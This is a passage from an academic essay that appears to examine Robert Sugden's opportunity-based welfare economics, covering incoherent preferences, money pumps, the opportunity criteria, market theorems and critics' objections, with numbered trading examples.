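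A drawback of using actual people is that their bargains depend on where they start. Someone with no savings and no other job offer may gain from accepting very low pay, and her employer may gain too. Rawls's parties would ask whether anyone should have to start in that position, and we can't answer that question by appealing to mutual benefit alone.

### Correcting mistakes that people admit

Bernheim suggests that much of behavioural welfare economics could be rewritten as advice to citizens. The economist would tell citizens to authorise a government to correct their mistakes, rather than telling a planner to correct them.

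Sugden agrees up to a point. If a policy is meant to correct an error, the people who make the error must first recognise it. Most of us would admit that we don't read all the small print when we renew our insurance, so we might gladly let a regulator decide which clauses matter most and make insurers display them prominently. But if car buyers don't believe that they neglect fuel costs, an economist can't use that supposed neglect to recommend fuel-economy rules to them.

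This condition is demanding, but it seems right for anyone who claims to help people as they themselves judge it. It also leaves a practical problem that Sugden's examples don't resolve. Some customers will admit to skipping the small print, others will insist that they read every word, and a regulation usually applies to them all. The careful readers might accept the regulation if it costs them almost nothing. If it raises their premiums, the economist needs to offer them some other benefit or give up the claim that everyone could agree.

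### Respect as well as benefit

Brennan and Kliemt (2021), in *Sugden's community of advantage*, doubt that Sugden can manage with so few moral assumptions. They argue that he must either judge from the neutral viewpoint he calls the "view from nowhere" after all, or rely on non-negotiable norms of respect between people.

Sugden can answer that he asks nobody to honour other people's choices for their own sake. Ruth has a reason to deal with Sam on terms he accepts, because otherwise he will keep his mug. But this assumes that Ruth can't just take it. Before people can trade, they need to share some understanding of who owns what and accept that nobody may use force. Brennan and Kliemt seem right that Sugden's argument needs people to respect each other at least this much, although this is much less than a full theory of welfare.

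The economist Shaun Hargreaves Heap raises a related doubt about why people would keep an agreement when they could gain by breaking it. Sugden draws on Adam Smith's idea of mutual sympathy, the pleasure people take in sharing one another's feelings, to suggest that people who trade can enjoy the fact that both sides benefit. Hargreaves Heap thinks Smith meant that people share a judgement about which actions are worthy. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith observed that we judge our own conduct poorly because we want to think well of ourselves, and that we learn rules of conduct by watching others. The shared judgement could concern fairness or honour as well as mutual benefit, so citizens might reject an arrangement that benefits everyone if it rewards luck or treats some people with contempt.

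Hargreaves Heap also suggests that markets may weaken mutual respect. Sugden (2023) acknowledges in *Self-realisation and usefulness* that some experiments have found that people give less weight to morality when they bargain or trade than when they decide alone. He responds that critics overlook the satisfaction people can find in being useful to one another. A plumber may work for the money and still be pleased to have fixed a customer's leak. This is a good reason not to treat every paid job as morally empty, but it doesn't establish that mutual benefit is all citizens want from their institutions.

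### What people want as voters and as shoppers

Brennan and Kliemt also see a conflict between Sugden's liberalism and his contractarianism. He favours extensive use of markets, but he also wants institutions that everyone could consent to, and voters often reject market policies. Sugden replies that he is only offering advice. He doesn't propose to impose markets on an electorate that has rejected them, just as economists who favour paternalism don't propose to bypass democracy.

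He accepts, however, that people may want different things as voters and as shoppers. When a developer wants to open a hypermarket in a small town, for example, many residents might vote to keep the traditional shops but still drive to the hypermarket every Saturday if it opens.

Brennan and Lomasky (1987), in *The Logic of Electoral Preference*, suggest that this is because voters care mostly about expressing what they stand for, while shoppers care mostly about what they will get. Suppose the hypermarket would save a resident £500 a year, and her vote has a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the matter. Voting against it then costs her an average of five pence in first-year savings. If she gets even a pound's worth of satisfaction from standing up for the old high street, she will vote to protect it. On a Saturday when she can save £10 by driving to the hypermarket, the same pound's worth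 of loyalty won't stop her. *Psychological dimensions in voter choice* finds that the relative weight of these motives differs between voting and shopping by a factor of many thousands.

Sugden says that his advice is for people in their role as market participants. He holds that neither the shopper's preferences nor the voter's have more authority, and he doesn't claim that the shopper is sincere and the voter is posing.

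That caution is warranted because a shopper's choice decides what goes in her own basket but has almost no effect on whether the high street survives. She may value the street at far more than £500 a year and still shop at the hypermarket, because staying away by herself wouldn't save the street. In that case the high street is a public good, like the neighbours' lamp, and her vote may be better evidence than her shopping of what she would agree to. Wicksell would ask whether the residents could divide the cost of keeping the street in a way each would accept.

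## Responsibility for one's own preferences, coherent or not

Sugden's advice to citizens assumes that they want more options. This is easy to accept if they know what they will do with those options, but it is less obvious why anyone should want the means to satisfy a desire that she might not have had in a different mood, or in a shop that displayed its goods differently.

In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, Sugden (2005) describes going into a shop on a hot day to buy a newspaper and passing a cabinet of chilled drinks, all sweet. He is thirsty but usually dislikes sweet drinks. He can't tell whether the thirst or the dislike is stronger, and he buys a drink. Suppose that people like him wouldn't have bought the drink if it had been on a lower shelf. His preference then depends partly on where the shop happened to put the drink. He may suspect this, but he still values being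 able to buy the drink when he wants it.

He can think this over on hot days and cold ones and reach the same conclusion each time, so his judgement that the opportunity is worth having can be stable even though his preference for the drink changes. This is how someone can want more opportunity without knowing what she will want. Sugden claims only that many people agree.

Incoherent preferences may be common. Sugden reports that people who face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes choose differently about a quarter of the time. He also describes an experiment in which Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played people an annoying sound. They asked each person whether she would listen to it again for a sum made from the first three digits of her social security number, so that 356 became $3.56. Then they asked for the lowest payment she would accept.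 People with numbers above the median asked for 60 per cent more than the rest. No single answer looked odd, and an economist would have trouble saying which answers showed how much people really minded the noise.

### Choices that belong to the same person

Whether a person wants options for later also depends on how she regards her future self. If she thinks of that self as a stranger with bad judgement, she may want the stranger to have few options. Sugden's responsible person treats her past, present and future choices as her own, whether or not they fit together. She needn't approve of them all. On Wednesday the traveller at the airport may wish that she had eaten the yoghurt, but if she is responsible in Sugden's sense, she will still accept buying the bun as her own choice and won't blame it on some weaker self.

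Sugden (2010), in *Opportunity as mutual advantage*, contrasts responsible agents with rational ones. In the usual economic model, coherent preferences make someone a single agent over time. A responsible person is a single agent because she regards all of her choices as hers. Responsibility in this sense doesn't mean prudence. The idea was prominent enough in Sugden's early work that a working-paper version of his 2004 article was titled *The responsibility criterion*.

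Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, object that Sugden never explains what makes the earlier and later choosers the same person. They read him as relying on people's ability to tell a story that makes sense of their lives, and they ask which self is supposed to tell it. But Sugden seems to need less than this, because he treats the continuing person as just the human being who makes one choice after another. She can take responsibility for two conflicting choices without a story that connects them. That seems enough for a healthy adult over a week or a year, but the objection is harder to dismiss over decades or after a serious illness.

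### Paying to end up where you started

The estate agent who charged an indecisive renter for each change of mind was running a money pump, a series of trades that exploits inconsistent preferences. Tom prefers an apple to an orange, an orange to a pear, and a pear to an apple. Suppose he has an apple and £10, and will pay 20p to exchange any fruit for one he prefers. A stallholder takes his apple and 20p and gives him a pear. Tom then pays 20p to swap the pear for an orange, and another 20p to swap the orange for an apple. He now has an apple and £9.40. If he keeps going, after 50 trades he will have an orange and no money.

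In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) presents the usual conclusion that inconsistent preferences are irrational. One reply is that someone who sees where the trades are leading can refuse to begin, so these preferences don't guarantee a loss. But some people will not look ahead, and we still need to know whether the trades have harmed them.

By the preference standard, the swaps have made Tom worse off. He had an apple and £10, and now he has an apple and £9.40, which is worse whatever he thinks of fruit, provided that he would rather have more money. Yet each swap gave him something he preferred at the time. An economist who judges welfare by preference satisfaction cannot accept all three preferences, and nothing in the cycle shows which one to reject.

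A responsible Tom would say that he wanted the pear and got it, then wanted the orange and got that, and that he paid 60p to keep changing his mind. He could still refuse a single offer to take 60p from him and leave him with the same apple. That option would be dominated because it gives him nothing he might want, whereas each swap offered him a different fruit.

Sugden works out this defence for Joe, who can buy a lottery ticket for £11 and later sell it back for £9. The ticket gives a 1 in 100 chance of £1,000. When Joe is unhappy he is drawn to risk and would rather have the ticket than £11. When he is happy he would rather have £9 than the ticket. Each mood is equally likely in each period, and he can't predict them. If he buys while unhappy and then cheers up, he sells, and has lost £2 for nothing. Sugden gives the possible results these values:

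| | Don't buy | Buy, then sell | Buy, then keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by unhappy Joe | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Judged by happy Joe | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose Joe starts out unhappy and is free to buy and sell the ticket. He will buy it, and there is an even chance he will then sell it. On average, this is worth 0.5 by unhappy Joe's values and −1.5 by happy Joe's. Unhappy Joe would prefer a rule against selling, which is worth 2 to him, and happy Joe would prefer a rule against buying, which is worth 0. If we give the two moods equal weight, complete freedom scores −0.5 and either rule scores 0. No other weighting gives complete freedom the highest score. An economist who tries to satisfy Joe's preferences will therefore want to take away one of his options.

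Sugden instead compares what Joe can do at each moment. Once Joe has bought the ticket, he can no longer have his original £11 and no ticket. He can have £9 or keep the ticket, and he might want either, so removing one option would take away something of value. The same is true of the earlier choice between buying and not buying.

The general rule is that one set of options is at least as good as another if, for every option in the second set, the first contains one that is at least as good by every preference Joe might have. Sugden applies the rule to the last choice and then works backwards. "Sell or keep" is better than "keep" alone, so being free to buy and then decide whether to sell is better than being free to buy but not to sell. On this analysis, complete freedom ranks above either restriction.

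This is a good answer about Joe's £2. People often pay to change their minds, as when they return a sofa and lose the deposit, and they don't usually conclude that the shop should have refused to sell it. The answer is less convincing after Tom's fiftieth trade. If he saw a list of that afternoon's trades, he could admit that every one was his own choice and still wish that somebody had stopped him. Sugden measures Tom's freedom and leaves out how he ended up, so his argument doesn't show that Tom would be wrong to wish this.

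Sugden claims only that people can coherently value this kind of freedom, and he accepts that some may not want it. This is a modest result, since he hopes to persuade each citizen separately. The argument also doesn't justify a stallholder who planned the trades to take all of Tom's money, although Sugden argues elsewhere that competition makes the overall effect of such traders benign.

### The Individual Opportunity Criterion and Mill

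Sugden bases the Individual Opportunity Criterion on this view of the person. By this criterion, having more opportunity is in each person's interest, whether or not her preferences are coherent. One opportunity set offers more than another if it contains all the same options plus another that she might conceivably want to choose.

The argument extends the pension adviser's reasoning to opportunity in general. A person values being able to do what she wants when she wants it, and a larger set of options lets her do this at least as well as a smaller one, whatever she turns out to want. Because she regards her future choices as her own, she isn't worried about what she will do with the extra options. Someone who doesn't trust her future self can accept the rest of the argument and still reject the conclusion. Fumagalli is therefore right to treat the responsible person as essential to Sugden's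 theory.

The phrase "might conceivably want" also needs care, because the option to eat gravel adds nothing to Ruth's lunch menu. In *Measuring Opportunity*, Sugden proposes measuring how far a person could satisfy preferences in general, rather than the ones she actually has. This requires some idea of what people could want, and Sugden conceded in 1998 that it seems to involve contestable ideas about normal or reasonable preferences. Fumagalli thinks Sugden's approach brings back the difficulties of preference purification. Those difficulties seem smaller here, since an economist can judge that nobody wants gravel without judging whether Joe ought to want cake.

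Sugden's emphasis on people's own desires owes something to Mill, who devoted a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) to individuality. Mill argued that people differ too much for one way of life to suit them all, and that they find out what suits them partly by experiment. He thought a sensible adult's way of arranging her life was best because it was her own, even if it wasn't the best in itself. He therefore wanted people to be free to act on whatever desires they had, so long as they didn't harm others. Sugden took up Mill's word in the title of *Opportunity as a space for individuality* (2003).

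But Mill was a utilitarian, and he valued individuality partly because making choices develops a person's judgement and character. Sugden says his own theory doesn't rest on Mill's philosophical premises. It requires only that people want the options and, as he argued against Buchanan, they needn't be trying to improve themselves. Mill's view offers more to someone who is still finding out what she likes.

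### Schubert's objections

The economist Christian Schubert doubts that the responsible person is someone people would want to be. Schubert (2015) argues that Sugden's standard assumes that people who are unsure of their future preferences will reject every kind of self-constraint. Sugden's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* is a reply to that article. Many such people do constrain themselves, like a smoker who leaves her cigarettes at home. This is awkward for a contractarian who wants to take people as they are.

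The formal theory devalues self-constraint. Suppose that, before the lottery, Joe could choose between complete freedom, a rule against selling and a rule against buying. By Sugden's method, the chance to choose a rule adds nothing, because complete freedom is already better than either restriction. It does no harm either, so Sugden has no reason to ban the sale of biscuit tins with time locks. This result is odd because the case for opportunity began with the value of being able to do what one wants, and unhappy Joe might very much want to stop himself from selling. Sugden's method gives weight to Joe's desires to buy and sell, but not to his desire to bind himself.

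In his reply, Sugden accepts that the responsible person is an ideal, and agrees with Schubert that it has something of the spirit of Disraeli's maxim, "never complain, never explain". He allows that self-constraint can be sensible, for example against a harmful addiction, but regards such cases as exceptional. Fumagalli answers that people constrain themselves far too often for such cases to be exceptional. Sugden later admitted that he had perhaps been "too casual" in doubting how often people acknowledge problems of self-control. His defence therefore depends on how common those problems are, and on whether the people who have them want fewer options.

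Schubert also thinks Sugden neglects how people learn their preferences. Ruth may find jazz boring until a friend takes her to a few concerts. If she hopes to develop new tastes, she will care how many options she has and which of them help her do so. In later work with Malte Dold, which Fumagalli quotes, Schubert compares Sugden's responsible agent to "a faceless being that stumbles through life".

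Dold and Mario Rizzo made a similar complaint, that Sugden should give more attention to people's sense of agency. Sugden replied that people can pursue such things through the options they have, for example by enrolling on an adult education course. This answer works if Ruth already knows she wants to learn something, but it helps less with tastes she can't imagine acquiring. The criterion also doesn't favour a concert hall over a second cinema, just as it didn't favour mugs over chocolate.

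### Children, dementia, addiction and deprivation

Sugden addresses his theory to reflective citizens who can follow an argument and decide whether to accept it, which excludes young children. A six-year-old who can spend her mother's savings has more options than one who can't, but hardly anyone would say that this alone is in her interest. Neither *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* nor Sugden's response to his critics explains how the opportunity criterion applies to her. Mill explicitly limited his principle of liberty to people with mature faculties.

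Parents can sometimes defend a restriction by appealing to opportunity. A child who has to go to school can't spend the morning playing, but she will be able to do more when she grows up. However, the restriction trades some options for others, and the Individual Opportunity Criterion doesn't rank such trades.

Dementia appears in Sugden's pension example only as a possible expense. A larger pension would help to pay for care, but by then someone else may be choosing the patient's care home. The extra money will benefit her only if that person spends it well. To judge this, we need some idea of what is good for her, and the opportunity criterion was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

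Another difficulty arises if a lifelong vegetarian develops dementia and asks for sausages. A responsible person regards her future choices as her own, even if they aren't what she wants now, so when she was healthy she should apparently have accepted the sausages in advance. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) explains, special concern for a future person seems to assume that she will be the same person. If the illness has destroyed her memories and convictions, her younger self might reasonably have doubted that the patient would be her. Sugden's idea of a continuing human being doesn't settle whether she would be.

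Sugden is clearer about addiction and intoxication. He says that someone who enjoys drinking but knows that it impairs her judgement might support laws against making serious long-term decisions while drunk. She would then be disavowing in advance the preferences she has when drunk. He suggests that economists could treat a choice made on disavowed preferences as if another person had made it, and analyse the situation as a game between the two.

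This fits a smoker who wishes she didn't want a cigarette even as she lights it. But another smoker may disavow smoking every Monday morning and enjoy it without regret every Friday night. Before treating her Friday self as another person, an economist has to decide to respect her Monday view rather than her Friday one. Infante and colleagues raised the same problem against preference purification with the example of Joe, who wants cake at the counter and regrets it in front of the mirror.

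Sen has long argued that people with few opportunities often adapt by wanting less, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they are doing. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive. Qizilbash (2006), in *Capability, Happiness and Adaptation in Sen and J. S. Mill*, finds a similar concern in Mill, who distinguished happiness from contentment.

Sugden's criterion does better here than the preference standard. A young woman who grew up in a village without a secondary school, for example, may never have wanted to attend one. The lack of a school does not make her worse off judged by her present preferences, but opening one would be in her interest by Sugden's criterion, because she might come to want it.

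But she may stay away because her family taught her that girls don't study. Once the school is open to her, the criterion gives an economist no reason to ask why she doesn't go. Sen would ask, because his capability approach judges people's lives by whether they are able to do and be what they have reason to value. Sugden worries that society, or a theorist, will then decide what people have reason to value and restrict their liberty accordingly. Qizilbash (2011), in *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, replies that this objection succeeds only against a narrow reading of Sen. He adds that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who also developed the approach, leaves people free to act on their desires as long as they don't harm others. Someone who takes Nussbaum's view can ask what the young woman's family taught her without forcing her to attend.

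## The interactive opportunity criterion and its market theorems

The Individual Opportunity Criterion considers one person's options at a time. But in a market, what one person can buy depends on what others will sell. At two coins an apple, Ann may be able to afford five apples, but Bob is free to sell as few as he likes. If he sells only one, she can't have five. Shops avoid this problem by keeping stock, but an economist who judged a market by adding up everyone's options would count many combinations of options that could never happen together.

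Sugden distinguishes individual opportunity from interactive opportunity, which is what the members of a group can achieve by trading with one another. His test of interactive opportunity applies to a whole market at once. He has proved that competitive markets pass it, even if nobody in them has coherent preferences.

### An exchange economy without preferences

The model covers a single period in which people exchange things they already own. Each person starts with an endowment of money and other goods. For example, Ann has 10 coins and no apples, and Bob has 2 coins and 6 apples. An acquisition is the net change in a person's holdings. If Ann buys three apples for six coins, her acquisition is (−6, +3), with coins listed first, and Bob's is (+6, −3).

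Nobody can give up more of anything than she has. A combination of acquisitions is feasible if the changes in each good add up to zero, so every apple one person gains must come from another. People can't throw things away, so the model can include things they would pay to be rid of, such as a bag of rubbish, which can have a negative price.

A regime lists an opportunity set for each person. Suppose people can trade freely at two coins an apple. Ann's set then contains every purchase from nothing up to five apples, including fractions, because the model treats goods as divisible. Bob can sell any amount up to six apples, or spend his two coins on one more. The test is the same whether these options come from an auctioneer who announces prices, a government planner, or competing traders like those in Sugden's 2004 article.

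Each person chooses one option from her set. Standard theory requires her choices from different sets to be consistent, but Sugden's model doesn't. Suppose Ann buys three apples when she may buy up to five, but only one when she may buy up to four. She could have bought either number both times, so no strict ranking can explain her choices, but the model allows them. It also allows her choices to depend on what she owned at the start, as the choices of Knetsch's students did. The model requires only that she chooses something from every possible set, and that her choice doesn't depend on what other people choose or are offered.

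A regime is market-clearing if the options people choose are feasible together. At two coins an apple, the market clears if Ann chooses to buy three apples and Bob chooses to sell three. If she chooses to buy four and he chooses to sell only three, the market does not clear at that price.

### Testing a regime by the trades it blocks

An acquisition is dominated for Ann if her opportunity set contains another that leaves her with more money and the same amount of every other good. If she can buy three apples for six coins, then buying three for nine is dominated, even if nobody has offered her that trade.

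*How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2012) gives a version of the Opportunity Criterion that also covers several periods. It has two conditions. First, the regime must be market-clearing. Second, whenever the regime doesn't allow a feasible combination of acquisitions, at least one person's part in that combination must be dominated. That person had no reason to agree to the blocked trade, so nobody has lost anything by its absence. If the trade is dominated for nobody, everyone involved might have wanted it.

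Under free trade at two coins per apple, Ann and Bob can exchange three apples for six coins if they want to. They cannot exchange them for nine coins or for three, but neither limit counts against the regime, because Ann can get the apples for six coins instead of nine and Bob can get six coins for them instead of three.

Now suppose a law bans trade. Ann and Bob can each only keep what they have, so the market clears. But the ban fails the test, because it stops them exchanging three apples for six coins, and this trade is dominated for neither of them. Ann can't get three apples for fewer coins, because she can't get them at all, and Bob can't sell three apples for more than six coins, because he can't sell them. A law that lets them trade at two coins an apple but limits each of them to trading one apple also fails, because neither has an option in which three apples change hands.

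These restrictions fail even if Ann can't stand apples. In Sugden's informal statement of the idea, people should be able to carry out any transaction they might want, where "might" covers every preference a person could plausibly have. The formal criterion doesn't depend on which preferences are plausible, except that it assumes everyone wants more money. A country that allowed free trade in everything except used chewing gum would therefore fail. Markets pass a stricter test than the informal idea requires, so this doesn't weaken the proof that they pass. But we can't conclude much from a regime's failure until we know which trades it blocks.

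The Opportunity Criterion covers only combinations for the economy as a whole, so a regime can also satisfy it while denying someone an option she could have had on her own. Suppose the government takes one coin from Ann, gives it to Bob, and then lets them trade freely at a price of two coins. Any other feasible outcome would leave one of them with goods that they could have had along with more money under this regime, so the regime satisfies the criterion. But Ann could have kept all 10 of her coins without anyone's help, and under the regime she can't.

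The stronger version of the criterion applies the same test to every group, from one person to the whole economy. It requires that any trade the members could carry out with their own endowments be either available to them or dominated for at least one of them. Sugden first called this the Strong Opportunity Criterion. In his 2018 book, it appears as the Strong Interactive Opportunity Criterion in the chapter *The Invisible Hand*.

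For a group of one, the criterion requires that each person can keep what she started with, or have the same goods and more money. Ann's tax therefore fails, even if Bob needs the coin for medicine. An economist could instead define endowments as what people own after tax, and free trade at two coins would pass again. But then the criterion can't help decide whether the tax was a good idea.

### Why a competitive market passes

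In a single-price regime, each good has one price in money. Everyone can keep her endowment or trade as much as she can afford at these prices, and some people may have better terms. A single-price regime that clears the market describes the opportunities people have in a competitive equilibrium. The Strong Market Opportunity Theorem establishes that every such regime satisfies the Strong Interactive Opportunity Criterion.

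To prove it, take any group and any feasible trade among its members that the regime doesn't allow. Value each person's part at market prices, counting what she gains as positive and what she gives up as negative. If q is the change in person i's holding of good g, and p is the good's price, her part is worth

vᵢ = Σ p_g × q_{i,g}

where the sum covers all goods and the price of money is 1. In the trade of three apples for nine coins, Ann's part is worth −9 + (2 × 3) = −3, and Bob's is worth 9 − (2 × 3) = 3.

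These values always add up to zero across the group, because whatever one member gains, another gives up at the same price. So either at least one member's part has a negative value, or everyone's part is worth zero.

If Ann's part has a negative value, she could trade for the same goods at market prices and keep more money, so her part is dominated. If everyone's part is worth zero, they are all trading at market prices, and each part is either available or dominated by the definition of a single-price regime. The parts can't all be available, because we assumed that the regime doesn't allow the trade, so at least one is dominated and the regime passes.

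The argument works for any group and needs no assumption about what people prefer, except that they want more money. Sugden points out that his model refers to people's actual choices only when it defines equilibrium as market-clearing.

Because of that reference, if apples cost 50 coins, the trade of three apples for six coins is dominated for Bob, since on paper he can sell three apples for 150 coins. There aren't 150 coins in the whole economy. Normally this regime would fail, because Bob would try to sell and find no buyer, so the market wouldn't clear. But suppose the high price makes him suspicious, so he keeps his apples, and Ann doesn't buy any. The market then clears without any sales, and the regime passes, although both of them might gladly have exchanged three apples for six coins.

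If Bob's preferences were coherent, his refusal to sell at 50 coins would be good evidence that he wouldn't sell at two. Without coherence, we can't infer this. Sugden himself notes that in this kind of model the options people don't choose may not be genuinely available. My example is far-fetched, because most sellers would gladly take 50 coins for an apple.

 
Still, the theorem guarantees less when a price can itself change what people are willing to do.

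The theorem matters only if some set of prices clears the market. Sugden proves that such prices exist under two further assumptions. The first is that total demand for each good changes smoothly as prices change. The second is that if any price is high enough, or far enough below zero, people as a whole want more money than there is. For example, apple owners will want to sell at an enormous price, and people will take in rubbish if the payment is large enough. The rest of the proof uses only a standard fixed-point theorem and the fact that everyone's purchases and sales balance at market prices.

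Economists usually derive smooth demand from coherent preferences. Sugden can't, so he offers his assumptions as plausible generalisations about large numbers of people. One shopper's erratic behaviour will hardly affect total demand. But if thousands of shoppers all stop buying when a price reaches £10, total demand will drop suddenly, and there may be no price at which the market clears exactly.

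Sugden sums up the theorem by saying that each person can get "whatever he wants and is willing to pay for". Here, being willing to pay means being willing to give up enough to induce others to supply the thing. Suppose Dan joins the economy with no coins and no apples. He has nothing to give up, so in this sense he can't be willing to pay for anything, however hungry he is. The regime still satisfies the interactive opportunity criterion, even though Dan's only option is to leave with nothing.

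### Two prices and the convergence theorem

A regime can satisfy the strong criterion even if the price for buying a good differs from the price for selling it. Suppose Ann starts with two apples as well as her 10 coins. She can buy apples for three coins each or sell them for one. Bob can buy them for one coin each or sell them for three. Ann buys two apples from Bob for six coins, and the market clears.

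No single price fits Ann's options, because she cannot buy at any price below three coins or sell at any price above one coin. The regime still passes. Bob has better terms than Ann for both buying and selling, so any trade at a price between one and three coins is dominated for him. Any trade that would suit him better than his current terms is dominated for Ann.

If the economy is duplicated, there are two Anns and two Bobs with the same endowments and options as before. One Ann could sell an apple to the other for two coins. The buyer would pay less than three coins and the seller would get more than one, so the trade is dominated for neither of them. The regime doesn't allow this trade, so it fails. Similarly, when a currency desk sells euros for more than it pays for them, two travellers going in opposite directions could both do better by trading with each other.

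The criterion counts the missing trade between the two Anns because it depends only on what they might want. The trade counts even though it may seem unlikely that either Ann would sell at two coins, since they behave identically and both are buying at three.

The Opportunity Convergence Theorem generalises this result. If a regime satisfies the strong criterion however many times we copy the economy, it clears the market and is as close as we like to having a single price for each good. More exactly, for any margin ε > 0, there are prices at which every trade a person could afford is within ε of one that is available to her or dominated.

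The proof first lists each person's missing trades, those that are neither available nor dominated. Suppose Ann is missing the chance to buy one apple for two coins or sell two apples for four. With three copies of her, two could each buy an apple from the third. In general, if some weighted mixture of missing trades adds up to zero, a large enough economy will contain a group that could carry out those trades together, and the regime will fail the criterion.

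A regime that passes at every size therefore has no such mixture, except within the margin. With two goods, we can plot all the missing trades on a graph and draw a straight line through the point of no trade that keeps them on one side. The slope of the line gives the price. With more goods, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. We need the margin because a group contains a whole number of people, so it can match the weights in a mixture only approximately.

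Exact copies of people are artificial, but they let an economist change the size of an economy while holding everything else fixed. Competitive markets pass Sugden's test, and the theorem shows that in a large enough exchange economy almost nothing else does. This stronger result will impress people who already accept the strong criterion, but others may see it as a reason to look more closely at what the criterion takes as given, especially the endowments.

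### How the criterion compares with Pareto optimality and the core

Each of these results has a counterpart in standard welfare economics. An allocation is in the core if no group could use its own endowments to make some of its members better off and none worse off. Francis Edgeworth conjectured in 1881 that the core shrinks towards competitive equilibrium as an economy grows, and Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved a version of this in 1963.

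| Judged by preferences | Judged by opportunity |
|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Opportunity Criterion |
| The core | Strong Interactive Opportunity Criterion |
| Every competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal | Every market-clearing single-price regime satisfies the Opportunity Criterion |
| Every competitive equilibrium is in the core | Every market-clearing single-price regime satisfies the strong criterion |
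| In large economies, the core shrinks to competitive equilibrium | In large economies, only regimes that are almost single-price satisfy the strong criterion |

If people have coherent preferences, any regime that satisfies the Opportunity Criterion leads to a Pareto optimal outcome. Suppose somebody proposes a feasible alternative that would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. If the regime already allowed it, Ann would have chosen her part of it. If the regime didn't allow it, it must be dominated for somebody, say Bob, who could have had the same goods and more money. Bob chose something at least as good as that, so the alternative would make him worse off. The same reasoning, applied to smaller groups, connects the strong criterion to the core.

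The reverse doesn't hold. If Ann hates apples and Bob has no wish to sell any, a ban on trade leaves them at a Pareto optimal outcome but still fails the Opportunity Criterion. The ban changes nothing that either of them does, so an economist who judges by preferences can ignore it, but Sugden objects because either of them might change their mind.

The difference matters most for people like Ruth and Sam, whose attachment to whatever they start with makes the Pareto principle give contradictory verdicts. The opportunity test depends only on whether they are free to trade. If mugs and chocolate bars both sell for £3 and the market clears, the regime passes no matter who starts with the mug, but it fails if a rule forbids them to swap. The test doesn't determine who should start with the mug.

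### What the model assumes and leaves out

The proof depends on the assumption that people always want more money. Sugden defends this by noting that in a model with only a few goods, money represents whatever else a person could buy, so wanting more of it is close to wanting more opportunity. But the assumption excludes generosity. Suppose Bob wants to give Dan an apple. Bob could sell the apple for two coins, so giving it away is dominated by selling it. A regime that banned gifts but let people trade at market prices would still satisfy the criterion. Standard welfare theorems have a related problem with people who would be happier owning less, and usually exclude them by assumption.

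The model also ignores the influence people have on each other's choices. Mitrouchev objects that imitation and advertising strongly affect what people buy. This matters for whether markets clear, but the rest of the proof doesn't depend on why people buy what they do. Sugden concedes that his book doesn't consider a kind of influence that is more damaging to his argument. A new hypermarket might change its customers' tastes, and these tastes might spread to residents who never shop there and weaken their sense of control over their lives.

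The criterion also leaves out more familiar side effects. If spray from Bob's orchard drifts over Dan's garden, Dan suffers without having traded with anyone, and the criterion cannot count this harm unless clean air is one of the goods that people own and exchange.

Sugden (2023) writes in *What the market does for us* that competitive markets provide "maximal opportunities" for people to combine to achieve what they want. In the basic model, which has no production, this means the most they can do by exchanging a fixed stock of goods. In the 2018 book, Sugden also discusses production, and he extends the theorem to economies in which people store goods and may change their minds over time.

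The book addresses several other gaps with arguments rather than theorems. Sugden acknowledges that his result concerns a highly idealised economy, and he supports regulation against cartels, the exploitation of monopoly power and some needlessly complicated pricing. A cartel would fail the test because, if all the apple growers agreed to sell no more than one apple each, Ann and Bob would lose the same trades they lost under the one-apple law.

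Railways are a harder case because carrying one more passenger costs almost nothing, so fares set at that cost would not pay for the track. Mitrouchev reports that the book also considers regulation for natural monopolies like this. For public goods such as the neighbours' street lamp, Sugden follows Buchanan in looking for arrangements that approximate voluntary exchange.

Crettez (2022), in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, observes that the regulations proposed in the book all expand people's opportunities for mutually beneficial transactions. This gives the regulations a common purpose but doesn't establish that a regulated economy would satisfy the strong criterion. Harless and Pancs (2022), in *A Review of Robert Sugden's Community of Advantage*, use simple economic models to try to unify Sugden's reasons for leaving people free to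 do what they want. They succeed only in part and find that several problems remain open.

The criterion's largest gap is distribution. Sugden accepts that markets can't guarantee rewards in proportion to effort or talent. He argues that people will go on supporting a market only if each of them can expect to share in its benefits, which typically requires some social insurance, though he doesn't think insurance can cover every undeserved loss. But if the government funds this insurance through taxes, and we measure endowments before tax, taxpayers can no longer keep what they started with and the regime fails the strong criterion. His case for social insurance therefore has to rest on the wider contractarian argument, and the criterion can apply only once citizens have settled who owns what.

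The criterion also doesn't protect anyone's particular options. If a newcomer arrives with a bag of coins and the price of apples rises from two coins to four, the most Ann can buy with her original ten coins falls from five apples to two and a half. The market satisfies the criterion both before and after the change, as long as it clears at each price. Sugden treats such effects as unavoidable, since people can have a wide range of options only if each person's options can grow or shrink with other people's choices.

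The criterion is also pass-or-fail, as Bernheim has pointed out. A ban on all trade and a ban on trade in chewing gum both fail, and the test does not measure how much worse the first would be for Ann and Bob. Sugden has since sketched an extension that ranks some regimes by how much interactive opportunity they provide.

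## Comparing arrangements that widen some people's options and narrow others'

The strong criterion is pass-or-fail, so it is of limited use to a government choosing between two imperfect arrangements. Even a reform that takes an economy from failing to passing may leave some people with fewer options than before.

Suppose Ann and Bob live in a valley where apples cost two coins each. As before, Ann has 10 coins, and Bob has 2 coins and 6 apples. On the coast, where apples cost six coins, Eve has 24 coins and Finn has 4 apples. The law forbids trade between the two regions. Ann buys three apples from Bob, and Eve buys two from Finn. Then the border opens and the price settles at four coins in both regions. Ann now buys one apple and Eve buys four, while Bob sells four and Finn sells one, so the market clears.

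| | Border closed | Border open |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Can buy up to 5 apples | Can buy up to 2½ apples |
| Bob | Can sell 6 apples for 12 coins | Can sell 6 apples for 24 coins |
| Eve | Can buy up to 4 apples | Can buy up to 6 apples |
| Finn | Can sell 4 apples for 24 coins | Can sell 4 apples for 16 coins |

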